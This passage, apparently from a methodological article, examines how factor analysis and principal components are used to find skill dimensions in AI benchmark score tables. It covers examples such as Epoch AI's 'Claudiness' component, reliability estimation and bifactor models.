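The last result is the best evidence for the weak factors, since a factor that consisted only of GPQA should disappear without it. But every run draws on the same set of models, so chance correlations among the remaining 43 tasks stay in the data. Even the runs with fewer models keep 70% of the full table's rows. The large angles with six or seven factors do not show that eight are necessary, because dropping a dimension of pure noise would also change the solution.

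In a stricter test in the same paper, some factors did not replicate. Maimon and colleagues found six factors in MTEB, a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical representations, then split the models into groups of 80% and 20% and analysed each group separately. The first three factors agreed well, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70° between the groups. The fifth depends mainly on one task, SummEval, and the sixth has no strong loadings, although its eigenvalue exceeds the one from random data. Some disagreement was inevitable because the smaller groups contained few models, but the factors that failed are the ones with the same weakness as precision and graduate-level reasoning.

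Most of the factors in Maimon and colleagues' study group tasks by output format, according to its appendix, although they argue that the factors reflect what tasks demand of a model and not superficial features such as format. Classification tasks load mainly on the factors for general language, entailment and social judgment, and generation tasks load mainly on those for long documents, instruction following and precision. A language model graded all the tasks listed for the long-document factor, while most of those listed for general language were scored with fixed metrics such as accuracy. Desai and colleagues found an effect of scoring format, so the long-document factor could partly reflect the grader.

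In a revised version of the paper, Maimon and colleagues ran principal component analysis on the same table, and some of the components rested on a single task. This would be expected, because the method keeps variance specific to each task. But two of the eight factors also rest almost entirely on one task, so the two methods differ in degree.

Another comparison used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Across the 13 models with ratings, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of .73 with the ratings, compared with about .86 for the plain average of the task scores. The 95% interval around .73 runs from about .30 to .91, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the skills improve on the simple average. The entailment factor may partly explain the skill average's lower correlation, because it correlated −.81 with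 the ratings but still counted positively in the average.

### A component that separates Claude models

Epoch AI used principal components on a score table with many gaps. It kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the highest score where a model had several reasoning settings. It then applied a logit transform and filled each gap with a distance-weighted average of the scores from the five most similar models.

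The first component, with about half the variance, spreads its weight widely. Its largest weight is .30, on GPQA Diamond, and several others are almost as large. The second component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest are consistent with noise. These are its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | .42 |
| OSUniverse | .37 |
| OSWorld | .35 |
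| Factorio Learning Environment | .33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −.26 |
| VPCT | −.28 |
| VideoMME | −.35 |

Agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps, have positive weights on this component, while vision and advanced mathematics benchmarks have negative weights. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

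Unlike the component in the six-test example, this one does not rest on a single test. The Agent Company accounts for only 18% of the squared weights. But several features of the method could have shaped it:

- Components are uncorrelated by construction. Since the first one has only positive weights, every later one must have some negative weights. The contrast between agentic tasks and vision is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, in which a model gets worse at one by getting better at the other.
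- The extreme models are close relatives. The top five include two releases of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the bottom five include two of GPT-4o and its smaller version. A few shared habits within two families could produce much of the component.
- Filling gaps from similar models can spread a family's profile. If a Claude model has no OSWorld score and its nearest neighbours are other Claude models, the filled score repeats their result. If the neighbours come from other companies, the filling weakens the pattern instead.

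Epoch AI uses the principal component to compare its two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them one by one because customers want them all. Both explanations have precedents. Early language models learned many tasks from predicting text, while AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

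The author sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, in which abilities do not carry over and developers must work separately to improve on each benchmark. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate work. The author proposes testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that models could not have trained on, still correlate with the general dimension. However, outsiders do not know what the models trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks are unusual.

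The evidence is weak, as the author acknowledges, and one strong general ability with some specialised training on top could also produce it. The component also does not show that agentic work is a single ability. Anthropic may have improved computer use, office tasks and game playing by unrelated methods, and the scores would still rise together because one company did all three. An analyst could check whether the agentic benchmarks also correlate among models from other companies, after controlling for general ability. If they do not, the component describes one company's priorities, which may still interest a customer choosing between Claude and GPT, but it should not be used as a skill score for every model.

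### Choosing by purpose

To predict other scores, the analyst can choose whichever method has the lowest error on held-out data. Kearns describes earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, who used three components of seven benchmarks to predict performance on more complex tasks. Their predictions were more accurate than those based on computing power or model size. In Kearns's own comparison, factors had a lower average error than components, but the difference was not significant. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the method, because the factors came from logit scores and took model size into account, while the components came from raw scores.

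Either method can lose information needed for prediction. Suppose a new task loads .8 on the general factor and .5 on puzzle ability. Under the invented suite's true correlations, two factor scores explain 67% of the task's variance, and so do two component scores. The seven benchmark scores explain 81%, because they include the puzzle benchmark separately. With few models, a regression on many benchmarks can fit noise, but a benchmark that closely resembles the new task should remain a separate predictor.

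Principal components are the natural choice for summarising many scores in a few numbers. They retain the most variance for any given number of dimensions, and their scores do not depend on a theory of what causes the correlations. In their textbook, Navarro and Foxcroft recommend components for summaries and factor analysis for finding underlying structure. A component in a summary needs a neutral description, such as "agentic benchmarks minus vision and mathematics", rather than the name of an ability.

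Common factors are better than principal components for making claims about abilities, because they leave out variance specific to a single test. Costello and Osborne also recommend letting the factors correlate, which matters for AI models because their abilities are usually correlated. A factor can support a claim about an ability if three or more tests load strongly on it and those tests do not also share a format or a grader. If an ability has only one test, switching to components adds no evidence. The analyst can report the score under the benchmark's name and look for outside information about its reliability.

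## Adding the information that one or two tests lack

The correlations in the invented suite do not show how much of the puzzle benchmark's uniqueness of .36 is puzzle ability, or how strongly each vision benchmark depends on vision. To work out either, an analyst needs a separate estimate of reliability, the answers to individual benchmark questions, more benchmarks, or prior assumptions.

### Measuring reliability separately

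A test's reliability is its communality plus its specific variance, so an analyst who knows the reliability can subtract:

specific variance = reliability − communality

The puzzle benchmark's specific variance is .89 − .64 = .25, so its puzzle loading is √.25 = .5. A plain benchmark has a reliability of .64, so its specific variance is .64 − .64 = 0. We can distinguish the two kinds of benchmark by their reliabilities, even though their correlations are identical.

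Knowing the benchmarks' reliability also narrows the range for a doublet. The vision factor can explain at most the reliable variance that general ability leaves unexplained. If both vision benchmarks have a reliability of .95, that variance is .31, and the vision factor explains between 20% and 31% of either benchmark's variance instead of between 17% and 36%. With the true reliability of .89, the remaining reliable variance is .25 for each benchmark, so neither loading can exceed .5. Both must be .5, because their product has to be .25.

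The specific variance is the difference between two estimates, so errors in either one affect it. If the analyst's communality for the puzzle benchmark is off by up to .10 in either direction, the specific variance is between .15 and .35, and the loading is between .39 and .59.

An analyst can get a first estimate of reliability from the number of questions. If a model answers a share p of N independent questions correctly, the error variance of its score is about

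p(1 − p) / N

With 200 questions and 60% correct, the error variance is .6 × .4 / 200 = .0012. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of .15, their variance is .0225, and the reliability is 1 − .0012/.0225, or about .95. If the standard deviation is only .05, the variance is .0025 and the reliability falls to .52. Only the spread of the models differs between the two cases, so the reliability and the communality must come from the same set of models. A developer's published reliability for a wide range of models is too high for a table of similar models.

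The formula combines two kinds of random variation, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates. Prediction noise is the variation between runs of a model on the same questions, and data noise is the variation that comes from which questions the benchmark contains. An analyst can measure prediction noise by running a model several times on the same questions and comparing the averages, but these reruns give no information about data noise.

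Suppose a model answers 125 of the 200 questions correctly 90% of the time, and the other 75 correctly 10% of the time. Its expected score is 60%. Prediction noise then accounts for .00045 of the error variance and data noise for .00075. For the set of models with a standard deviation of .05, and assuming that all of them have this split, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
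| 200 questions, one run | .52 |
| 200 questions, five runs | .61 |
| 200 questions, unlimited runs | .63 |
| 400 questions, one run | .68 |

Doubling the number of questions reduces the error in a score more than any number of reruns. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated the intraclass correlation on a code benchmark, which is the share of the variance in single answers that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from .59 to .95 depending on the model, compared with .63 for the invented model. At the values in that range, unlimited reruns would remove between 5% and 41% of the error variance in a score.

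The formula overstates the error that matters for factor analysis, because all the models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set lowers every score, and a shift common to all models does not change any correlation. An analyst who has each model's answers can avoid the problem by splitting the benchmark:

1. Divide the questions at random into two halves. Keep questions that share a passage or a picture in the same half.
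2. Score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores over the models.
3. Convert the correlation r into the reliability of the full benchmark with 2r / (1 + r).
4. Repeat with many random splits and average the results.

The halves of the puzzle benchmark would correlate .80, which gives 1.60 / 1.80 = .89.

Other reliability coefficients can define error differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examined a language model that graded responses against a list of yes-or-no criteria. KR-20, a measure of how well the items of a test agree with each other, was .5223 for the judge's verdicts and .5231 for reference verdicts that contained no grading error. The .52 therefore mostly reflected the responses and criteria rather than the judge's reliability. Similarly, a low KR-20 on a benchmark with varied questions may have little to do with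 grading.

The method can also fail in the opposite way. If the grader favours long answers on every question, models that write at length score higher on both halves, and the analyst counts the bias as reliable variance. The subtraction captures everything repeatable that is specific to the benchmark, so interpreting the result as puzzle ability requires a further assumption.

### Fixing the error of a single benchmark

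An analyst can build the reliability into a structural equation model, which is a factor model that also specifies how the unobserved variables affect each other. For the puzzle benchmark, the steps are:

1. Add an unobserved variable for performance on puzzles, and fix the benchmark's loading on it at 1. This gives the variable the same scale as the benchmark.
2. Fix the benchmark's error variance at (1 − reliability) times the variance of its scores, which is .11 here.
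3. Let the general factor affect the new variable.

The new variable has a variance of .89. The general factor explains .64, and the remaining .25 is separate from general ability. This is the earlier subtraction in another form, but the statistical model can also relate the .25 to another variable, such as each AI model's performance on a customer's task.

*Extending basic principles of measurement models to the design and validation*, a paper on questionnaires for patients, describes a version that fixes the error at zero, which assumes that the test measures its target perfectly. In the invented suite, this would count all .36 of the puzzle benchmark's uniqueness as ability, and it would do the same for a plain benchmark whose uniqueness is all error. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* gives the example of a single survey item about parents'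 education. Researchers have to assume a reliability for such an item because they cannot estimate it from the data. With a benchmark of hundreds of questions, an analyst can estimate reliability by splitting the questions into parts and comparing the scores.

Hayduk and Littvay (2012), in *Should researchers use single indicators, best indicators, or multiple indicators*, argue that one or two good tests of each unobserved variable are often enough, that three may occasionally help, and that more are rarely worthwhile. In their view, a single test of a new ability adds more than a redundant test of one already in the model.

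Their deeper objection is that using several tests can give a variable the wrong meaning. A common factor is whatever its tests share, which may not be what affects other variables. In one of their examples, a survey of Catholic seminary students included two similar statements about God. A model that attributed responses to both statements to one belief fitted the data, but its diagnostics showed clear problems, and the statements turned out to reflect two beliefs with different causes and effects. In another example, ten measurements of how close people let an experimenter come did not fit a single common factor, although all ten used the same procedure and participants.

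Hayduk and Littvay therefore fix the error variance of the best test, usually at a value above zero, and estimate a second test's loading and error variance freely. The fixed value depends on which ability the analyst wants to measure. Suppose that .10 of the puzzle benchmark's specific variance comes from skill with its answer format. An analyst interested in this exact kind of puzzle would fix the error variance at .11. One interested in puzzles of any format would count the .10 as error too and fix the error variance at .21, which leaves .15 for the ability. The analyst can get the .11 from a split-half estimate, but the .10 is a judgement about the benchmark's content.

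Factor analysts reply that the data may be unable to correct that judgement. Hayduk and Littvay agree that if the error variance could not have been estimated from the data, a wrong value does not worsen the fit or trigger any warning. They recommend halving and doubling the value to see what changes. For the puzzle benchmark, halving the error variance to .055 raises the puzzle loading from .50 to .55, and doubling it to .22 lowers the loading to .37. For the vision doublet, fixing the first benchmark's error variance at .11 gives two loadings of .5, while fixing it at .05 gives .56 and .45 with exactly the same fit.

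The factor analysts have the stronger argument for AI suites. Hayduk and Littvay's method relies on a theory of which unobserved variables affect which others, because those effects test the meaning of each variable. No comparable theory exists for AI capabilities, and analysts usually let all the factors correlate freely. A suite with one test for each of 12 abilities would cover more abilities than a suite with three tests for each of four, but it could not show that any of the 12 extends beyond its own test. Hayduk and Littvay's advice is more useful once other evidence has established an ability and the analyst wants to study its effects. Halving and doubling is worth doing in either case.

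### Analysing questions instead of benchmark totals

Splitting the puzzle benchmark into random halves turns a singlet into a doublet. The halves correlate .802, and general ability accounts for .577 of that. The remaining .225 is puzzle variance, which corresponds to .25 in the full benchmark because its scores contain less error. An analyst can assume that the two halves have equal loadings because the split was random. That assumption is much less safe for two vision benchmarks from different developers.

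An analyst can treat every question as a separate test. A benchmark with 200 questions then easily satisfies the counting rule, which requires at least three tests for each factor.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, did this for more than 4,000 open models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six benchmarks contain 20,743 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the researchers drew a small random set from each benchmark 400 times. They fitted six structures to each draw:

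| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | .09 | .31 | .90 |
| One general factor | .06 | .70 | .87 |
| Benchmark factors that depend on a general factor | .05 | .76 | .89 |
| Benchmark factors that correlate freely | .05 | .76 | .55 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | .05 | .80 | .91 |
| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | .04 | .86 | .58 |

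These are medians over the draws. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures improvement over a model in which no questions correlate, and .95 or more is good by convention. AUC is the probability that the fitted structure predicts a higher chance of success for a correct answer than for an incorrect one, so .5 is no better than guessing.

Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, the bifactor model. The sixth fits the correlations better but predicts held-out data poorly, which suggests it fits noise. Although the bifactor model predicts best, the evidence for it is weaker than that ranking implies. Its CFI of .80 is well short of .95, and a model with unrelated benchmark factors predicts almost as well (.90) despite a CFI of .31. The prediction test therefore provides little evidence about whether the general factor exists, and the correlations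 between benchmarks are much clearer evidence.

The benchmark factors are what matters for singlets, because each one represents what a single benchmark measures beyond general ability. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliable the factor scores were, with and without a general factor in the model:

| Benchmark | Without a general factor | With a general factor |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | .84 | .68 |
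| MATH Level 5 | .83 | .62 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | .69 | .29 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | .62 | .25 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | .29 | .29 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning in stories) | .32 | .29 |

Most of what the MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard factors measured reliably was general ability. The instruction-following and mathematics factors also reliably measured a good deal that was separate from general ability. The low reliabilities are partly due to the small number of questions sampled. Ten times as many questions would raise a reliability of .29 to about .80, if the added questions measured the same thing.

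A control experiment casts more doubt on the benchmark factors. Hardy and colleagues shuffled the questions among the six benchmarks, so that each became a random mixture, and refitted the structures. The flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit is weak evidence that a benchmark's questions depend on an ability specific to that benchmark.

The factors also left correlations between questions unexplained. For each pair of questions, Hardy and colleagues tested whether the model would fit better if the parts the factors didn't explain could correlate. Some pairs stayed related under every structure, including pairs from different benchmarks. Other questions were less related than the structures predicted, most clearly those in IFEval and MuSR, possibly because training for instruction following helps on IFEval and hurts on MuSR. In a later analysis, a leaderboard label for instruction-tuned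 models had a coefficient of 1.82 on the IFEval factor and −1.03 on the MuSR factor.

A factor for a single benchmark can arise without any distinct ability:

- **Format.** If every puzzle requires an answer in a strict layout, models that often break the layout lose points throughout the benchmark.
- **Contamination.** If some models saw the questions during training, they do better on all of them, and the questions correlate more strongly with each other than with the rest of the suite.
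- **Grading.** If the grading program fails to recognise one developer's style of answer, that developer's models score lower on every question.

Hardy and colleagues show that if a hidden trait with variance σ² affects two questions with weights b₁ and b₂, it adds b₁b₂σ² to their covariance, exactly as an ability would. Adding more questions from the same benchmark makes the factor more reliable but does not reveal its cause. The researchers also note that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb leftover correlations between questions. Nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

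### The dispute over correlated remainders

Psychologists have argued since the 1940s about how to treat two questions or tests that share something beyond the common factors. An analyst can let the unexplained parts of their scores correlate, add a small factor for the pair, or ignore the connection.

Ignoring a doublet distorts the other results. In the invented suite, a one-factor model that ignores the vision doublet gives the vision benchmarks general loadings of .86 instead of .80, because it attributes part of vision's contribution to general ability. Letting the residuals of the two vision benchmarks correlate brings all seven general loadings back to .80.

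The objection is that an analyst can improve any model this way. Seven benchmarks have 21 pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about one by chance. A benchmark with 200 questions has 19,900 pairs, of which about 1,000 would look significant even if no remainders truly correlated. Freeing the largest correlations makes the model fit the current data better and new data worse. Hayduk and Littvay call such correlations "fudge-factors" because analysts often add them without any theory of what connects the two tests.

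Both sides are right about different situations. When the content of two tests gives a reason to expect a connection, ignoring it causes a known error, and freeing one correlation adds only one parameter to the model. When the only reason is a large leftover correlation, the analyst is picking the most extreme of many chance results. For a benchmark suite, this means listing the pairs of tests that share a subject, format or grader before looking at the correlations.

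An analyst can look for pairs that are not on the list by fitting the general factor without the suspected pair. In the invented suite, the five other benchmarks all load .8. Their correlations with the two vision benchmarks imply that the vision benchmarks also load .8, which leaves .25 of the correlation between the vision benchmarks unexplained. A one-factor model of all seven leaves only .16 unexplained, because the pair has already distorted the general factor. Leaving the pair out therefore shows a doublet more clearly, provided there are enough other benchmarks. A pair found this way still needs to be confirmed in new data.

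Kano models a doublet either with correlated remainders or with a factor that has equal loadings, and the two models fit equally well. But the word "factor" suggests an ability on which each AI model has a score, and one unexplained correlation is not enough to support that.

### Adding tests in different formats

A third vision benchmark settles the division between the first two, as the formula for three tests showed. If the new benchmark loads .8 on the general factor and .4 on vision, its correlations with the first two depend on their vision loadings:

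| Vision loadings of the first two benchmarks | Their correlations with the third |
|---|---|
| .50 and .50 | .84 and .84 |
| .60 and .42 | .88 and .81 |

Both rows produce the same correlation of .89 between the first two benchmarks, so the original suite cannot distinguish them. With 96 distinct AI models, the gap between .88 and .81 would be about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect. With 30 models, it would be only about 1.6 standard errors, so even the right additional benchmark does not help much if few models have scores on it.

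The calculation assumes that vision is the only thing besides general ability that the three benchmarks share. Suppose the first and third both ask multiple-choice questions about charts, and the common format adds .05 to their correlation. The formula then gives

a² = (.25 × .25) / .20 = .31

and the first benchmark's vision loading comes out as .56 instead of .50. Three tests fit perfectly either way, so nothing warns the analyst. If all three have the same format, the factor is a mixture of vision and format.

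The benchmarks should therefore test the same ability but differ in everything else, including the answer format, the source of the questions, the grader and preferably the developer. The grader is especially important because Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted correlations better than a shared concept did. A puzzle factor would be more convincing if one benchmark had typed answers that a program checks, another had multiple-choice questions and a third required the model to act in a game.

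An analyst can also add a test of the format. Hayduk and Littvay suggest finding a test that uses the suspected method on unrelated content, and modelling the method as a separate variable with an equal effect on every test that uses it. For the puzzle benchmark, this could be a set of very easy questions with the same strict answer layout. If models that fail the easy questions also do badly on the puzzles, part of the puzzle factor is skill with the layout. The questions must still be hard enough that some models get some wrong, because a test on which every model gets the same score can't correlate with other tests.

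The more the benchmarks differ in format, the less they share, and the common factor may become broader than the ability the analyst wanted to measure. If the first two vision benchmarks test chart reading and the third tests naming objects in photographs, the common factor is vision in general. Whatever is specific to chart reading appears as a correlation between the first two remainders, and identifying it would take a third chart test. Despite this drawback, adding tests is the only one of the four remedies that can show an ability extends beyond a particular benchmark.

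### Adding prior assumptions

Bayesian factor analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the analyst sees the scores. The program combines the prior with the scores to produce a posterior distribution. If the scores are informative, the prior has little influence.

The prior has a lasting influence on a doublet's loadings. Every pair of vision loadings that multiplies to .25 fits the invented suite equally well. Testing more AI models makes the product more certain, but the posterior along the range from (.42, .60) to (.60, .42) keeps the shape of the prior. An analyst whose prior favors equal loadings will get equal loadings back, with an interval that a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

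A Bayesian model from September 2026 is an example of how much assumptions can contribute when most scores are missing. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index from one scale to four skill axes. Only 6% of the cells in its table are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores. The test-takers include nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts, and each setting of reasoning effort counts as a separate test-taker.

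Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four positive loadings and a difficulty. The model weights the abilities by the loadings and adds them up, and an S-shaped curve converts the sum into an expected score no lower than the guessing rate. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one.

The developers ran the program many times from different starting points. Without further assumptions, the runs settled on two different sets of axes. They then added two assumptions:

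- Some groups of people are at least as good as others on every axis. For example, domain experts cannot rank below skilled generalists, and a committee cannot rank below its individual members. The scores cannot overrule this.
- Each new release in a model family is probably better than the one before, with a larger expected gain after a longer interval. The scores can overrule this.

The developers also compared how well each version predicted scores left out of the fit. The last column shows the difference from the final version on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better:

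| Version | Runs | Sets of axes found | Prediction compared with the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10 | 1 | −1,000 |
| Three axes, both assumptions | 12 | 2 | −191 |
| Four axes, no ordering assumptions | 12 | 2 | −107 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 12 | 2 | −109 |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Four axes without either assumption already achieved about nine tenths of the improvement over a single axis, which is good evidence that one number does not describe all these test-takers. The human ordering alone did not make the runs agree or improve the predictions. Adding the assumption about model families did both, but the developers did not report a version with only that assumption, so the human ordering may still contribute.

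Even then, six of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller AI models differently from the other four, although all ten found the same axes. Both versions described the scores equally well, but their forecast dates for AI models overtaking various human groups differed by months to years. The six-to-four split does not mean that the majority version has a 60% probability of being correct, because the number of runs that reach each version depends partly on where the runs start.

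Agreement between runs shows that the assumptions and scores together favour one answer, but the assumptions could still be wrong. For example, recent models' positions on the axis for older question-answering benchmarks come from the assumption that new releases improve, because no AI model released after mid-2024 has taken any of the eight benchmarks that define the axis most purely. The developers recognised this and left the axis out of their forecasts.

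### The axis led by ARC-AGI and VPCT

The developers named one of the four axes "Fluid Intelligence". It aligns most closely with ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI and VPCT, which they describe as abstract puzzles. At first sight, this axis looks like the puzzle factor that the invented suite could not identify, but with the three tests needed to identify it.

However, ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 are two versions of one benchmark. Under the rule of one column per benchmark family, they count as a single test, so the leading benchmarks are reduced to a doublet, ARC-AGI and VPCT. Other benchmarks with smaller loadings help determine the axis's direction, but they also depend on the other abilities. Including both ARC versions may shift the axis towards skills specific to ARC puzzles.

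The human test-takers may also shape the axis. Three volunteers averaged 99.9% on VPCT, and average people scored 77% on ARC-AGI, but highly educated people outside their own field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. AI models often show the opposite pattern. An axis for "easy for people, hard for AI" would explain much of this contrast even if the puzzles share no ability that distinguishes AI models from one another. The four-axis model does not show whether the axis reflects such an ability or only the contrast between people and AI.

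Most readers would look to the axis to see whether the best AI models have passed average humans, and the answer depends on the run. They likely have in the majority version, but they are still behind in the minority version.

An analyst could refit the model without the human groups and with only one ARC version. If ARC-AGI and VPCT are still the main benchmarks on the same axis, differences among AI models support it. If the axis disappears or its main benchmarks change, it depended on the human comparison or on the duplicated benchmark. A stronger test would add a third family of puzzles in another format and run it on the AI models already scored on the other two.

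## Checking whether a small factor is real

An analyst can check a small factor in three ways. The first is to repeat the analysis on new AI models. This guards against a chance result but not against format effects, because a shared answer format that makes two benchmarks correlate in one set of models will usually do so in the next. The second is to use other benchmarks of the same ability, which must have a different format to rule out a format effect. The third is to check whether the factor and general ability together predict an outcome better than general ability alone, which shows whether the factor matters outside the suite.

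### How to run the checks

A doublet can be checked on new models with a single partial correlation. In the invented suite, the analyst removes from each vision benchmark whatever the average of the other five benchmarks predicts, then correlates the remainders. The true value of this partial correlation is .74. Without a vision factor it would still be .15, because an average of five benchmarks measures general ability imperfectly. With 30 new models, the gap between these values is about four standard errors, so a table too small for discovering factors can be large enough to confirm one. The analyst has to name the pair in advance, and the new models must be distinct from those in the first table, preferably from other developers.

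To check whether a shared format explains the correlation, the analyst replaces one of the two vision benchmarks with another that has a different answer format and grader. If the partial correlation falls to about .15, then probably either the original two correlated because of their format rather than a shared ability, or the new benchmark tests something else.

For the prediction check, suppose a customer's chart-reading task loads .6 on general ability and .4 on vision. The general factor score from the invented suite explains 38% of the variance in that task, and adding the vision score raises this to 49%. The check works only if the task's format differs from the benchmarks', because a format factor would also predict a task that shared their format. A failed prediction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an ability can be real but irrelevant to the chosen task.

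### The dispute over intelligence tests

Human intelligence tests have the longest record of disputes over small factors. A commercial test consists of several subtests, which its publisher groups into factors. In a 2007 article, Thomas Frazier and Eric Youngstrom asked whether publishers were claiming too many factors. *Factor analysis of IQ tests* (2007), a blog post about the article, lists some of the pressures they blamed for the increase. Theories of intelligence had become more complex, and publishers wanted tests that clinicians could interpret in more detail and that included minor factors that might interest researchers.

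Frazier and Youngstrom were also concerned that some publishers based their factor counts only on confirmatory factor analysis, or on the most lenient rules for exploratory analysis (reported in Canivez and Watkins, 2010). A confirmatory analysis tests how well a structure chosen in advance fits the scores. A good fit shows that the structure is compatible with the scores, but a simpler structure may be compatible too.

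In *Are Contemporary Intelligence Tests Overfactored?*, McGill (2017) checked whether statistical rules for the number of factors agreed with the publishers' structures for several widely used tests. He concluded that the earlier concern about overfactoring may have been overstated.

Individual tests can still fail the check. In *Complementary Exploratory and Confirmatory Factor Analyses of the French WISC–V*, Lecerf and Canivez found no evidence for five factors in their exploratory analysis of the French edition of a children's intelligence test. The general factor accounted for about 67% of the common variance, and the smaller factors for 3.6% to 11.9% each. Lecerf and Canivez advise users to emphasise the total score.

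The usual rules for counting factors miss small ones next to a strong general factor, so a low count does not prove that the publisher's other factors are absent. A small share of the variance does not prove this either. The vision factor in the invented suite is real by construction, yet it accounts for 10% of the common variance, which is within the French test's range. Frazier and Youngstrom's criticism is strongest when a publisher's only evidence is a well-fitting confirmatory model. The publisher then needs new evidence for the extra factors, such as replication or prediction.

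### How common weak factors are

Psychologists often fit bifactor models, which have a general factor and a smaller factor for each group of tests or questions. Petras and Meiser (2024), in *Problems of Domain Factors with Small Factor Loadings in Bi-Factor Models*, collected 28 such models from 26 articles, mostly on questionnaires. They used articles in which an earlier review had found at least one non-significant estimate, so their sample exaggerates how common such estimates are. But they were also common in the review itself, appearing in 47 of 82 articles.

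Petras and Meiser measure a factor's strength by adding up its squared loadings. A sum of 1 means the factor explains as much variance as one test has. Just over half of the group factors had a sum below 1, and about one in six were below .5. A quarter of all questions had a loading between −.2 and .2 on their group factor but above .5 on the general factor.

Weak factors appeared at every sample size, so small samples were not the cause. Petras and Meiser point instead to how developers choose questions. Many questionnaires were developed using models without a separate general factor. In such a model, a question can load strongly on its group's factor merely because it measures the general trait. Developers who judge a new vision benchmark by its correlation with existing ones could make the same mistake.

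Petras and Meiser then simulated 300 combinations of sample size, loadings and number of tests per factor, with three or six tests for each group factor. Several things went wrong with weak factors:

- **Detection depended on the test.** A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the model with and without the factor, found a factor with three loadings of .5 in 98% of samples of 200. Testing only whether the factor's variance differs from zero was much less sensitive. In conditions where either test sometimes failed, it found the factor 26 percentage points less often on average.
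- **Factor scores stayed unreliable.** When the squared loadings added up to 1, the true factor determined only about 50% to 70% of the variance in the estimated scores. Larger samples barely improved this.
- **Unnecessary factors stopped the calculation.** When the model included a group factor that did not exist in the simulated population, the program failed to reach a solution more than 30% of the time in every condition.

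Petras and Meiser recommend a sum of squared loadings above 1 for any group factor that an analyst wants to measure, and they consider three or four questions per factor too few in most cases. These thresholds may be too strict for benchmarks, which often have less error than single questions. The invented vision factor's squared loadings sum to only .5, but if both loadings are known to be .5, its scores would share 68% of their variance with true vision ability.

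Statistical significance settles little about what a small factor measures, as a reanalysis of a quality-of-life questionnaire shows. The data came from 2,322 adolescents with scoliosis, who answered 20 questions in four groups. Leaving out any group factor made the model fit much worse, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰². Yet the back-pain and physical-activity factors had sums of only .71 and .77, and one back-pain question had a negative loading on the back-pain factor. The questions in each group clearly share something beyond the general factor, but it may not be what the factor's name suggests.

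The published strength of a factor also needs checking. In *Looking Beyond Fit Indices*, Li (2023) reviewed a small sample of bifactor studies and found that group factors had an average reliability of .32 after allowing for the general factor. Li's recalculated reliabilities matched the reported ones in only 13 of 22 articles.

### When two different models fit equally well

Even strong correlations may not settle which abilities have their own factor. Suppose a suite has several benchmarks each for coding, mathematics and vision. Benchmarks in the same category correlate .80, and benchmarks in different categories correlate .64. Two models reproduce these correlations exactly:

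| | Model with three category factors | Model without a coding factor |
|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks on the general factor | .80 | .89 |
| Other benchmarks on the general factor | .80 | .72 |
| Coding benchmarks on a coding factor | .40 | none |
| Other benchmarks on their category's factor | .40 | .54 |
| Correlation between the mathematics and vision factors | 0 | .44 |

Dropping the coding factor changes the meaning of the general factor from what all three categories share to what the coding benchmarks have in common. The other two factors then describe what mathematics and vision add to that.

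*Hierarchically structured factor models* (Petras, 2024) simulated cases where the two kinds of model are not exactly equivalent and found that fit measures still hardly distinguish them. Petras concludes that being able to define a factor with positive variance "does not prove the existence of anything in particular". An analyst should therefore either report both models or decide what "general" means before claiming that coding does or does not have its own factor.

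Petras also suggests a way to avoid adding factors only to complete a scheme. The analyst starts with a general factor, adds only group factors with a clear justification, and uses part of the sample to find pairs of tests that need correlated remainders. The analyst then estimates the final model on the rest of the sample. Few benchmark tables have enough distinct AI models to split, but later releases can replace the second part.

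### Three factors in 29 language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) began the factor analysis of language models with *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language benchmarks. A rule that balances fit against the number of factors suggested three, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together the factors explained 82% of the variance.

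The fit was poor, with a CFI of .70 and an RMSEA of .26, both far outside the conventional limits. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few models and ran a Bayesian analysis as a check. It gave much the same three factors, so the result is less likely to depend on the estimation method. But both analyses used the same 29 models, so a chance pattern among them would appear in both.

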